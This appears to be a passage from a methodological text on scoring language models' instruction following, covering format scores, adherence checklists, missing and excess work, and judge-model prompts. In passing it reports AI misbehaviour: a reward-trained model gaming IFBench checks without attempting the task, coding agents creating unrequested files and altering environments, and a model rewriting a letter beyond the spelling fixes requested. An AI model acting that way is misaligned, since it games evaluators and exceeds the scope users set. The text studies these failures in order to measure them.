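An experimenter doesn't have to choose between these views of format, because the same set of outputs can yield both scores. A strict score counts an output as correct only if the content is right and every requirement of form is met. A tolerant score counts any on-task output whose content is right. Suppose the shop's request for a JSON object gives these results on 100 complaints:

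| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extractable | 97 | 95 |
| All requirements of form met | 86 | 36 |
| Right department, in any form (tolerant score) | 80 | 78 |
| Right department, all requirements met (strict score) | 72 | 31 |

The strict score falls by 41 points and the tolerant score by 2. The two differ by the number of right answers in a faulty form, so

strict score = tolerant score − right answers in a faulty form

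There were 8 such answers under the original wording and 47 after the rewording, so 39 of the 41 points lost come from form and 2 from content. Dividing the loss this way needs no averaging, unlike dividing a drop between *p* and *c*.

Scoring only correctly formatted outputs would bring back the selection problem that affects on-task accuracy. The share naming the right department would rise from 84 per cent (72 of 86) to 86 per cent (31 of 36), even though the model named the right department less often overall.

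Combining the two scores into one figure also loses information. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) scored a competition on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad using exact matching and chrF, which gives credit for partly matching text. They expected exact matching to be too harsh on small differences in form and chrF to be too generous. They ranked entries by the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). The winning entry scored 12.41 by exact matching and 31.57 by chrF, a combined score of 19.79. An entry that scored 19.79 on both would have tied with it despite getting many more answers exactly right. Sánchez and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting both scores.

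A breakdown of the failures is also useful if readers know how tolerant the scorer was. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of 5,823 failures by 18 models were wrong answers, 3 per cent were refusals and 2 per cent were responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer. Technical errors, which include malformed responses, made up 0.1 per cent. A language model graded the answers and could presumably accept a correct one in nearly any form, so departures from the requested form would mostly not have appeared among the failures. The low rate of technical errors therefore does not show that the models rarely got the form wrong.

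Scoring format and content separately describes the errors but doesn't explain their cause. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that asking for structured output made reasoning and writing worse in every open-weight model tested, but had little effect on recent closed-weight models. Most of the damage came from the request, not from software that forces the output into a structure. Some of the shop's 2-point loss on content might therefore be a side effect of wording that stressed the JSON more. *The Format Tax* also found that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely and then reformatted the answer in a second pass. The shop could run both wordings this way. If the gap in content disappeared, the demand for JSON would be the likely cause. If it remained, something else in the new wording would be making the model choose the wrong department.

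## Adherence metrics and the measurement of scope

The shop's request for a JSON object contained several requirements that a program could check. An adherence metric extends this to any instruction by splitting it into requirements, checking each one, and scoring the output by how many it meets. One requirement can be the task itself, and others can limit how much the model does, so a single list could in principle reveal both a change of task and a departure in scope. In practice, the usual ways of combining the checks into a score hide a change of task, and most lists cover only half of the possible departures in scope.

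### Splitting an instruction into requirements

The instruction "List three risks in this contract, in French, one line each" has four requirements: the output must list risks, contain three items, be in French, and give each item one line. A program can check the last three, but the first needs a person or a judge model. Published benchmarks split instructions about as finely. According to *LIFT* (2026), InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, an average of 4.5 each.

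Two adherence scores are common: the share of all requirements that the outputs meet, and the share of outputs that meet every requirement in their prompt. Zhou and colleagues reported both in 2023 for IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6 per cent of the requirements and met every requirement on 76.9 per cent of the prompts. Under loose scoring, which allows stray asterisks and an extra first or last line, the figures were 85.4 and 79.3 per cent.

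The share of outputs meeting every requirement falls quickly as the list grows. If a model meets each requirement with probability *q*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* with probability

q^k

If a model meets each of seven requirements independently with probability *q*, it meets all seven 87 per cent of the time when *q* is 0.98 and 81 per cent when *q* is 0.97. A one-point drop on each requirement therefore lowers the overall score by about six points. A rewording that adds a requirement would also lower the score, even if the model were just as reliable on each one.

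IFEval no longer separates strong models. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent, which they took as a sign that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. By November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3 per cent.

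*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to check responses against requirements written by experts, rather than relying on requirements that a program can check. The experts wrote 1,645 dialogues and a list of requirements for each, averaging between six and ten depending on the category. A response passes only if it meets every requirement on its list. GPT-5's average pass rate was 77.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's was 74.7 per cent. In one example, the user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, and the response meets six of seven requirements but fails because it doesn't italicise or underline its headings. A response about restaurants would also fail, so the pass rate doesn't distinguish a formatting mistake from performing the wrong task.

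### A different task that scores 75 per cent

Suppose a model answers the request about the contract with a three-line summary in French. The summary meets three of the four requirements because it has three items, is in French, and keeps each item to one line. The table compares it with three real attempts at listing risks.

| Output | Lists risks | Three items | In French | One line each | Share met | Meets all |
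|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three risks in French, one line each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| Three risks in English, one line each | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 75% | No |
| Two risks in French, one line each | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 75% | No |
| Three-line summary in French | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% | No |

The summary and the list in the wrong language get the same value on each score, so neither average would change if a rewording turned every English list into a French summary.

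Giving the task a larger weight reduces the problem but does not remove it. If listing risks counted three times as much as each other requirement, the summary would score 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. A list of risks that was in English, had the wrong number of items and ran over the line would get the same score.

IFEval and IFBench are even more vulnerable, because they check only the added requirements and never the main request. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example in which the prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and requires the answer to use certain words, highlight at least six sections and run to at least 972 words. The printed output just repeats the required words in bold and doesn't attempt the pricing question, but it scores 100 per cent if it is long enough.

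That model had been trained with rewards for meeting such requirements, so an ordinary chatbot would probably not do this. But the training also changed its behaviour in less extreme cases. When GPT-4.1 rated how well the responses answered the prompts with the added requirements removed, it rated the responses from before the training higher, although the later ones met more of the requirements. Adherence can therefore rise while the model does less of what the user mainly wanted.

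### Checking the task type first

The remedy is to check the task type first and score the other requirements only if it passes. With *t* equal to 1 if the output performs the requested type of task and 0 if it doesn't,

type-first score = t × (other requirements met / other requirements)

The French summary now scores 0. The English list and the list of two risks each meet two of the three remaining requirements and score 67 per cent.

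Several benchmarks use rules of this kind. In ComplexBench, as *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes it, failing one requirement automatically fails every requirement that depends on it. Such rules remove what *WEAVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls "phantom credit", the points that a later step earns while an earlier step it depends on is incomplete.

To measure task substitution, however, the first check must cover only the task type. *KWBench* (2026), which tests professional work, gives zero to any output that fails a mandatory requirement, and one of its examples is a financial model with the wrong discount rate. That output may well deserve a zero, but it is still a financial model, so a count of zeros under this rule would mix failed attempts with changes of task.

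The drawback of the type-first rule is that one wrong type label can wipe out the whole score. If a labeller wrongly decides that a perfect list of risks is a summary, the list drops from 100 per cent to 0, whereas its plain share would drop only to 75. The opposite mistake raises the French summary from 0 to 100. For an instruction with four requirements, a type error therefore changes the score four times as much as it would change the plain share. It makes sense to have a person read the outputs that fail only on type, because some will be real substitutions, like the summary, and the rest will be the labelling errors that distort the score most.

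*Interlock* (2026) sorts requirements into groups, so an output that fails an essential requirement loses only the points in that requirement's group. A mistaken label therefore removes fewer points, but an output that does another task can keep the points from the other groups.

The average type-first score over many outputs is *p* times the average share of the other requirements that on-task outputs meet. As with accuracy, the two factors need separate columns, and the second can have the same selection effects as *c*.

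### Parts of a request left out or invented

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, applied requirement scoring to what they call intent hallucination, in which a model ignores part of a query (omission) or responds to something the query doesn't contain (misinterpretation). For example, when asked to summarise an article that nobody had supplied, GPT-4o invented one and summarised it.

Their Constraint Score has a language model split the query into requirements and sort them into three groups. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and the rest are optional. If group *g* has *N* requirements, of which the response meets *M*, and each carries the group's weight α, the score is

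CS = 10 × Σ αg·Mg / Σ αg·Ng

Under these weights, a failure on the action lowers the score more than a failure on a detail. But the score is still a weighted share, so doing the wrong thing does not by itself reduce it to zero.

In one of their tests, models had to summarise and compare three articles, one of which was missing, and the right response was to point this out. Only 6 per cent of GPT-4o's responses were perfect, yet its average score was 7.60 out of 10. The imperfect responses must therefore have averaged about 7.4, which counts as partial satisfaction on the researchers' scale.

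Some of these failures were task substitutions. In one test, models were asked to rate how well a response answered a query in light of an article, again with one of the three missing. Hao and colleagues read the outputs and found that models often rated how well the response summarised the article instead. They also found that models violated requirements about subjects and actions more often than those about place, time or quantity. A separate column for the action would have given a rough measure of *p*.

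The evidence that the score works is a comparison with human scores on 1,000 responses. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 for a model that rated each response from 1 to 10. The comparison favored the score, because the human annotators also worked through the list of requirements and calculated a Constraint Score. All 1,000 responses came from the tests of omission, so the comparison doesn't show how well the score handles the invented material and altered requests in the other half of the benchmark. The models are also old by now.

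### Measuring missing and excess work

Omission is one direction of scope. A model can also do things nobody requested, and most lists of requirements contain nothing that such an output would fail. Each direction needs its own measure:

coverage = requested parts done / parts requested

excess share = amount of output outside the request / total output

For text written from scratch, the amount can be measured in words. If the shop asks for a one-sentence summary of Ms Hale's complaint and gets the 10-word summary followed by the 15-word apology, coverage is 1 and the excess share is 15/25, or 60 per cent.

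For editing tasks, it is better to count edits, since most of the output should be a copy of the input. Suppose Ms Hale wrote, "I recieved two kettels last week and both were broken. I want my money back, you usless people." The shop asks a model to correct the spelling, and it returns, "I received two kettles last week, but unfortunately both were damaged. I would appreciate a full refund." Leaving punctuation aside, the model made five edits:

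| Original | Output | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| recieved | received | Yes |
| kettels | kettles | Yes |
| and | but unfortunately | No |
| broken | damaged | No |
| want my money back, you usless people | would appreciate a full refund | No |

The model corrected two of the three misspellings and deleted the third along with the insult, so coverage is 67 per cent. A program that looks for misspelled words would still give the output full marks, because none remain. Three of the five edits were outside the request, so the excess share is 60 per cent. Both measures are necessary, because a model that returned the letter untouched would have no excess but also no coverage.

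Counting edits treats the last row as one edit, although it replaces seven words. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, use a measure that takes length into account. They count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the output, divide by the length of the longer text, and subtract the same figure for the smallest possible fix:

excess distance = d(output, original) − d(smallest fix, original)

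Excess distance has been applied to units of computer code, but it also works on words. For example, a rewritten letter is 12 word edits away from its 18-word original, and correcting the original's three misspellings takes 3 edits. The excess distance is 12/18 − 3/18, or 0.50.

Researchers in grammar correction have long used the first pair of measures, but they call coverage *recall* and report one minus the excess share as *precision*. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on sentences by learners of English, comparing a plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors with a prompt that demanded minimal edits and banned paraphrasing. With the second prompt, the precision of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 45.3 to 56.4 per cent and its recall fell from 46.9 to 27.6. A larger share of its edits were among the expected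 corrections, but it left many more errors uncorrected.

The field's usual summary, F0.5, combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that this is because benchmarks treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. Qwen3-8B's F0.5 went from 45.6 to 46.7, so a reader who saw only that figure would think the two prompts had almost the same effect. However, a failed attempt to fix a real error also lowers precision, so low precision isn't purely a matter of scope.

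Text with no errors removes that ambiguity, because every edit to it is unnecessary. *CLFEC* (2026) includes a set of error-free Chinese passages and counts the edits models make to them. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.09 edits per 100 characters in one set-up and 0.39 in another. A paraphrase experiment could also test each wording on a few error-free texts with very little extra work.

Zhu and colleagues inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. One bug needed a change to a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Both repairs score the same on the usual measure of success, the share of programs that pass their tests.

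The wording of the request also varied. The plain version ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added that the model should keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the added instruction lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, while the share of programs passing their tests rose by only 2.3 percentage points. The wording therefore had a large effect on scope that the success rate barely reflected. It would be unfair to call the extra code under the plain request disobedience, since "complete" somewhat invites additions. Because the two requests differ in meaning, the comparison doesn't test the effect of paraphrasing.

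Excess distance closely matched developers' judgements of which repair was more faithful to the original. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and where a majority chose one as more faithful, that repair had the smaller excess distance in 96.9 per cent of pairs.

### Coding agents that exceed the request

Agents, which read and edit files and run commands by themselves, have more opportunities to do too much than a model that only returns text. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests several agents on tasks such as completing a function, deleting a file or running a test. It records 11 kinds of misbehaviour, most of them forms of excess, such as creating files nobody requested or altering code that should have stayed unchanged. Programs check for seven of these by comparing files, and a judge model, Gemini-3-Flash, checks for the other four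 by reading the agent's log.

The judge found that Claude Code failed to do what the instruction asked in only 0.5 per cent of runs on tasks that involved running or testing a function. But the agent left unrequested files behind in 79 per cent of these runs and made unnecessary changes to the computing environment in 28 per cent. A study that measured only whether the agent followed the instruction would have given it a nearly perfect score.

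Two of the labels combine behaviours that a study of task substitution needs to separate. The label for reading files applies if the agent skips a file it needs or opens one it doesn't need. One agent got this label in 98.5 per cent of runs on the same group of tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the agent read too little or too much. The label for instruction following applies if the agent fails at the task, completes only part of it or does something unrelated, and only the last of these is a task substitution.

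Perhaps partly for this reason, judge models had trouble with the instruction-following label. Three people labelled each of 200 runs, and the majority determined the reference label. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the majority on instruction following 72.0 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 70.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 68.5 per cent. Gemini and Claude had lower agreement on this label than on the other three they judged, while DeepSeek did worse on excessive use of computing resources, at 48.0 per cent. The kappas for instruction following were 0.37 for Gemini, −0.03 for DeepSeek and −0.12 for Claude, so DeepSeek and Claude agreed with people no more than chance would predict.

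Do and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long logs, in which a judge must keep track of everything the agent did. They also note that kappa drops when a label is rare, but they apply this point to environment changes and resource use. Failures to follow instructions were common for most of the agents, so rarity is a weaker explanation there. Claude Code's 0.5 per cent is therefore somewhat doubtful, whereas the 79 per cent is more reliable because it comes from comparing files.

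Even the 79 per cent figure depends on what counts as part of the request. The testing task allows the agent to create an isolated set-up for its tests when needed. Someone judged that a test script left behind afterwards was outside the request, but a programmer who wanted to rerun the test might disagree.

### Where a request stops

Format is easier to label because a requirement such as "one line each" includes its own limit, whereas "correct the spelling" names an operation without specifying where it ends. Changing "its" to "it's" could be a correction of spelling or of grammar, and many people who ask for spelling corrections would welcome either. Researchers on grammar correction have never agreed on one limit, and Karpo and Chernodub describe two accepted versions of the task, only one of which permits rewriting for fluency.

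Asking for minimal edits doesn't define the task's scope either. Karpo and Chernodub write that such an instruction "states a goal without saying which edits are admissible". They tried listing 25 permitted categories of correction in the prompt and declaring everything else off-task, which helped two of the three strongest models. An experimenter can label edits with such a list whether or not the prompt includes it. But if the prompt leaves it out, the excess share partly measures how well the model's edits match a limit it wasn't given.

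Missing work is easier to label than excess work, because the instruction names the parts required, while the possible unrequested changes are endless. *Interlock* narrows these to a finite list with "preservation criteria", which specify what should stay the same. For Ms Hale's letter, the criteria might be that she still demands her money back and still calls the staff useless. The rewritten letter more or less meets the first criterion but fails the second.

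Even when the smallest fix is known, a longer repair doesn't always contain unnecessary edits. Zhu and colleagues had people examine 100 working repairs with a large excess distance. Of the cases the reviewers could decide, 82.3 per cent contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid but longer alternative fixes.

Some of this uncertainty matters less in paraphrase experiments, because they compare wordings and don't need the true excess under either. A limit that is slightly too strict inflates the figures for both wordings. The comparison fails if the wordings imply different limits, as "Correct the spelling in this paragraph" and "Fix this paragraph" do. It can also fail if one wording produces more borderline edits than the other, so labellers should mark those separately. In the rewritten letter, the new comma after "week" is borderline. If we count it as a sixth edit, the excess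 share is 50 per cent if the request covers it and 67 per cent if it doesn't. If the ranges calculated this way for two wordings don't overlap, the borderline edits can't account for the difference between them.

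## Asking a judge model which task was performed

A program can count the lines in the French summary of the contract, but it can't easily tell that the text is a summary and not a list of risks. A judge model can, so researchers often use one to label the outputs. The label depends on what the experimenter shows the judge and asks it, and a poor choice of either can make the label reflect how well the model did the task instead of which task it did.

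### What the judge sees

The judge always needs the output and usually the input. Deciding which wording of the instruction to include is harder. Suppose the shop rewords "Summarise this complaint in one sentence" as "Deal with this complaint in one sentence", and the model writes the apology to Ms Hale.

| Wording shown to the judge | What the judge can decide | Likely verdict on the apology |
|---|---|---|
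| Original | Whether the output does what the experimenter wanted | Off-task |
| Paraphrase | Whether the output does what the model was told | On-task |
| Both | Either of these, and whether the wordings ask for the same thing | Off-task under one, on-task under the other |
| Neither | Which task the output looks like | A reply to the customer |

Showing the judge the original wording holds every output to one standard, which fits the definition of the requested task as fixed in advance, but it counts any fault in the paraphrase against the model. Showing the paraphrase is fairer because the judge sees the request the model received, but the standard then changes with the wording. If "Give me this complaint in one sentence" leads the model to write to the customer, it may also lead the judge to accept the letter, and the substitution would not be counted.

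A judge model's verdict can depend on which wording of the instruction it is given. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with an instruction to "invert" the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One output negated the sentence and another swapped its nouns. They found the instruction ambiguous, so they changed it to ask for a syntactic inversion, for which a correct answer is "Covered with snow were the trees." A judge given only the original wording could fairly accept the negation, but one given the new wording should call it a different task.

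A judge shown both the original wording and the paraphrase can give a verdict on each. If the verdicts often differ, the paraphrase probably asks for something else, and the experimenter should recheck it. A judge shown neither wording names the task from the input and output, and a program compares that name with the requested task. The method of Wang and colleagues, which infers an instruction from a response, is similar. In a paraphrase experiment, withholding the wording prevents it from influencing the label, but the judge can't assess format or scope because it doesn't know what the instruction required.

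An experimenter can measure the wording's influence on a judge with little work. The judge labels fifty outputs shown with the original wording, then labels the same fifty shown with the paraphrase. Any change in the labels beyond the ordinary variation between runs comes from how the judge reads the instruction.

The judge's accuracy also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge scored pairs of texts written by language models, and its rankings matched people's for 88 to 92 per cent of pairs, depending on the kind of writing task. Agreement fell to between 72 and 78 per cent without the scoring rubric, and to between 56 and 72 per cent without a good reference text. These pairs tested judgements of quality. When the judge is asked which task was performed, a single reference summary could lead it to treat any text unlike the reference as off-task, including a bad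 summary. Giving it one short sample for each candidate task would be fairer.

Leaving out information also limits what the judge can detect. Hua and colleagues gave their judge no format instructions, for instance, so it could not have detected a response in the wrong format.

### Which question the judge answers

Asking a judge model "Was the instruction followed?" is a poor way to measure *p*, because the answer is no for the summary that mentions toasters, the summary in five bullet points, the apology and the refusal. The instruction-following label of Do and colleagues was hard to interpret because it mixed the same kinds of output.

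The output labeled better can be the one that doesn't attempt the requested task. In another pair from Zeng and colleagues, the instruction asks for a nickname. The first output asks the user for an interesting fact to base it on, and the second offers the nickname "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues label the first output as better because hardly anyone would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. That is a reasonable view of which output serves the user, but only the second output attempts the task, though feebly. A judge that correctly answered "Which output performs the requested task?" would therefore disagree with the official label.

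It is better to ask the judge which task the output attempts. The judge can choose from a list or name the task freely. A list gives labels that an experimenter can count, provided it includes "none" and "other". Free naming can reveal an unexpected task, but the judge may call one letter "an apology", the next "customer service" and a third "resolving a complaint". Somebody then has to decide which names mean the same task, and that decision can change *p* as much as the outputs do. A sensible compromise is to let the judge name tasks freely in the trial run, then choose from the finished list.

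The order of the list of tasks may also matter. Zeng and colleagues showed each pair of outputs to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 with a plain prompt preferred the same output both times in 90.6 per cent of pairs, but Falcon-180B, when it had to explain its choice, did so in only 12 per cent. They varied the order of outputs, not task names, but a judge that favours the first output would probably also favour the first task name. Rotating the list from one output to the next at least prevents the same task from always benefiting.

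The judge also needs an instruction to ignore correctness. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses separate scoring rubrics for different sets of test pairs. The rubric for pairs in which one output answers a similar instruction rightly tells the judge to look for an exact match with the requested task, but it also covers correctness. A judge that follows it could reject the toaster summary for either reason.

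Two further sets of pairs from Zeng and colleagues give some evidence on whether a judge can set quality aside when told to. In one set, the instructions deliberately request an unhelpful output. GPT-4, with some general rules in its prompt, chose the output that complied 97.5 per cent of the time. In the other, the instruction constrains the words used and gives that constraint priority over quality. GPT-4 chose the complying output only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The likely reason for the difference is that unhelpfulness is obvious, whereas a constraint on words takes careful checking. The type of task is usually obvious too, so the 97.5 per cent figure may be the better guide to how well a judge would identify the task, though neither set tests that.

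For the shop's complaints, a question that separates identity from quality might read:

> Below are a customer's letter and a text that a model wrote after receiving an instruction about the letter. You will not see the instruction. Which of these is the text an attempt at, even a bad one? (a) summarising the letter; (b) replying to the customer; (c) naming the department responsible; (d) more than one of these (state which); (e) no task, such as a refusal, a question or a blank; (f) another task (name it). Ignore whether the text is accurate, well written, complete or in a suitable format. A summary with the wrong facts is still a summary. Quote the words that best show the task, then choose one option from (a) to (f).

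The toaster summary should get (a), the apology (b), and "This is a delivery problem" (c), whether or not that answer is correct. The judge doesn't have to decide whether an output is good. A separate prompt can then be used to check whether the outputs with the requested label are correct, which gives *c*. The quotation makes the judge's mistakes easier to find, because a person can quickly see if the judge mistook "You tell us that both kettles arrived broken" for a summary.

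### Choosing between a task and its neighbour

LLMBar is the closest published test of whether a judge model can tell which task was performed. It contains 419 pairs of outputs. In each pair, one output follows the instruction and the other departs from it, and the judge has to pick the one that follows it. One hundred pairs, called Natural, come from existing collections of human preferences. Another 134, called Neighbor, closely resemble task substitution, because the wrong output answers a similar instruction.

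Zeng and colleagues built the Neighbor pairs from large collections of instructions. For each instruction *I*, they looked for the most similar other instruction *I′* whose similarity stayed below a limit ε:

I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ with sim(I, I″) < ε

The limit excludes instructions so close to *I* that an answer to one would also answer the other. In one pair that was kept, *I* asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and *I′* asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. A fairly weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered *I*. The answer to *I′* came from the collection, where a stronger model or a person had written it. The judge therefore compares the bare number 96 with a well-written explanation of the formula 6*s*², and should choose the number.

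These pairs are harder to judge than the substitutions an experimenter would normally meet, for two reasons. The substitute is usually the better written output, by design. Zeng and colleagues also had four ChatGPT-based judges assess each pair in both orders, and dropped any pair on which most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. When experts who hadn't prepared the pairs labelled a sample from LLMBar's adversarial part, which includes Neighbor, they agreed on 57 of 60, so the right answers are not obscure.

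The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent with different prompts. Guessing would score 50.

| Prompt | Natural | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to pick the better output | 93.5 | 64.2 |
| With general rules | 95.5 | 78.7 |
| With rules and a written explanation before the choice | 94.5 | 75.0 |
| With rules and a reference answer written by GPT-4 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| With rules and criteria written by GPT-4 for the instruction | 93.0 | 83.2 |
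| With rules, criteria and a reference answer | 96.0 | 85.4 |

The rules account for 14.5 of the 21.2 points gained on the Neighbor pairs. They require the judge to consider first whether the output carries out the instruction, and only then how helpful, accurate or detailed it is, and to penalise outputs that contain more or less than the instruction requires. GPT-4's trouble with the plain prompt therefore came largely from the word "better", which let it reward good writing. The criteria narrow the comparison further with up to three questions about the particular instruction.

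GPT-4's wrong choices under the plain prompt were mostly consistent. It made the same choice in both orders for 89.6 per cent of the Neighbor pairs. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it chose the right output both times for 79 pairs and the substitute both times for 41, and that its choice depended on the order for the other 14. With the fullest prompt, it chose the substitute both times for only 16 pairs. Weaker judges did far worse than guessing. ChatGPT scored 17.9 per cent with the plain prompt, which the filtering helps to explain, but Llama 2 70B, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored only 19.0.

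In a paraphrase experiment, the judge normally sees one output at a time. Zeng and colleagues also tested this setup by having GPT-4 give each output an overall score from 0 to 9 and comparing the scores. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 63.8 per cent with the plain prompt and 85.1 per cent with the fullest, counting ties as half right. With the plain prompt, the right output scored higher in 64 of the 134 pairs, the substitute scored higher in 27, and the two tied in 43. In 70 pairs, then, an overall score would not have shown that one output had answered the wrong instruction.

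LLMBar's Neighbor pairs can't show whether a judge recognises a failed attempt at the right task, because the output on the requested task is always a good answer. When LLaMA-7B calculated the area of the cube as 144, Zeng and colleagues corrected the answer to 96 before using the pair. They wanted each pair to have an objectively better output.

Some substitutes have the same task type as the requested task. In another part of LLMBar, the instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong output explains "bigger fish to fry". A judge could correctly label both outputs "explaining a phrase", but those labels would not show that the phrase had changed. If this kind of error is likely, the experimenter needs to ask the judge separately what the output is about.

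GPT-4's scores date from 2023, and more recent results come from smaller judges or from sets that mix the Neighbor pairs with others. *VERA* (2026) reports averages over the four parts of LLMBar designed to mislead judges, including Neighbor. Judges built on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored between 55 and 60 per cent after standard training. Further training that concentrated on verdicts likely to be wrong raised their scores to 65 and 70 per cent. These were still below GPT-4's averages on the same four parts, which were 73.1 per cent with the plain prompt and 82.8 with the fullest.

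Chat Hard, a section of the benchmark RewardBench, also includes LLMBar pairs. Jayarao and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 60.1 per cent on Chat Hard with a plain prompt, 68.9 with a rubric and 78.8 when it reasoned before answering. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50 per cent even with reasoning. *S2J* (2025) lists Chat Hard scores from 56 to 77 per cent for eight judges with about 7 billion parameters.

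For larger models, *VERA* collects published scores from *RewardBench 2* (2025), where the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. On the section about following precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 39.7. A wrong response in that section may have only missed a detail of the instruction, rather than done a different task, so these scores are weak evidence about whether a judge can recognise that a model substituted another task. They do show that judging whether an output followed an instruction was still hard for leading models in 2025.

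### Judging one requirement at a time

In LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, the wrong output answers a different instruction from the one the judge sees. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses responses that models produced for the same instruction the judge sees. The instructions come from existing benchmarks, along with lists of requirements that people wrote or checked. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses. The judge sees an instruction, a response and one requirement, and decides whether the response meets the requirement. The test contains 3,486 such judgements, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard.

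The scores depend heavily on how Pan and colleagues chose and labelled the cases. Four judge models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) first checked every response against its whole list of requirements. Pan and colleagues dropped any requirement on which all four agreed. The judges then checked the disputed requirements again, individually, and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the case became an easy one, labelled with their shared verdict. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the reasons and decided. If those two agreed, the case became a hard one. Otherwise, Pan and colleagues dropped it.

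This is the balanced accuracy in per cent of some of the judges they tested:

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in making the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.41 | 55.97 | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55 | 75.89 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.28 | None in the labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.04 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.65 | One of the four first judges |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.08 | One of the four first judges |
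| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.55 | Helped to set the hard labels |
| o3 | – | 84.81 | Helped to set the hard labels |

GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, was barely better than guessing on the hard cases. o3 scored highest, at 84.81 per cent, but it had helped decide the right answers. Its score therefore partly measures how often it agreed with its own earlier verdict, which it had given after reading the other judges' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped decide the answers and scored only 73.55 per cent, so taking part in the labelling doesn't guarantee a high score. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.04 per cent is more convincing evidence that a strong judge can handle these cases.

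The selection has the opposite effect on the four first judges, so GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look less accurate than they are. A case counts as hard only if the four disagreed about it, which means at least one of them was wrong each time. Their average accuracy on the hard cases therefore could not have been above 75 per cent when Pan and colleagues made the selection, however accurate they were in general.

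The labels contain errors. Two people labelled a random sample of 160 cases, both easy and hard, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The official labels matched theirs 85.0 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. In an earlier trial on cases with human labels, the verdict of the two deciding models was right for 85.4 per cent of the cases that the first four judges disagreed on, while o3 alone was right for 79.9 per cent. If the hard labels are about 85 per cent correct, a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85 per cent on them. The difference between o3 and a perfect judge is then too small for this test to measure.

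Neither set of cases represents ordinary outputs. Pan and colleagues kept 17 per cent of the 20,685 requirements in the original lists, all of them disputed at least once. Judges agreed immediately about most of the others, and unanimous verdicts were usually right in the earlier trial, so a judge should be much more accurate on a whole experiment than on either set.

Pan and colleagues also compared judging a single requirement with judging the whole list at once. The table shows the judge's percent balanced accuracy on a sample of the easy and hard cases when it gave its reasons first.

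| Judge | Method | Easy | Hard | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One requirement at a time | 95.7 | 63.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole checklist | 79.8 | 59.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One requirement at a time | 88.0 | 62.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole checklist | 77.2 | 57.6 | 69.9 |

GPT-4.1 gained about 12 points by judging one requirement at a time, but the test favours that method. The easy labels are verdicts that GPT-4.1 and three other judges reached by considering requirements individually, on cases where the checklist had produced disagreement, so GPT-4.1 would be expected to agree with them when it uses the same method again. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling and still gained 7.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but smaller. The question about task type therefore deserves its own prompt, rather than one line in a list of checks on length, language and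 layout.

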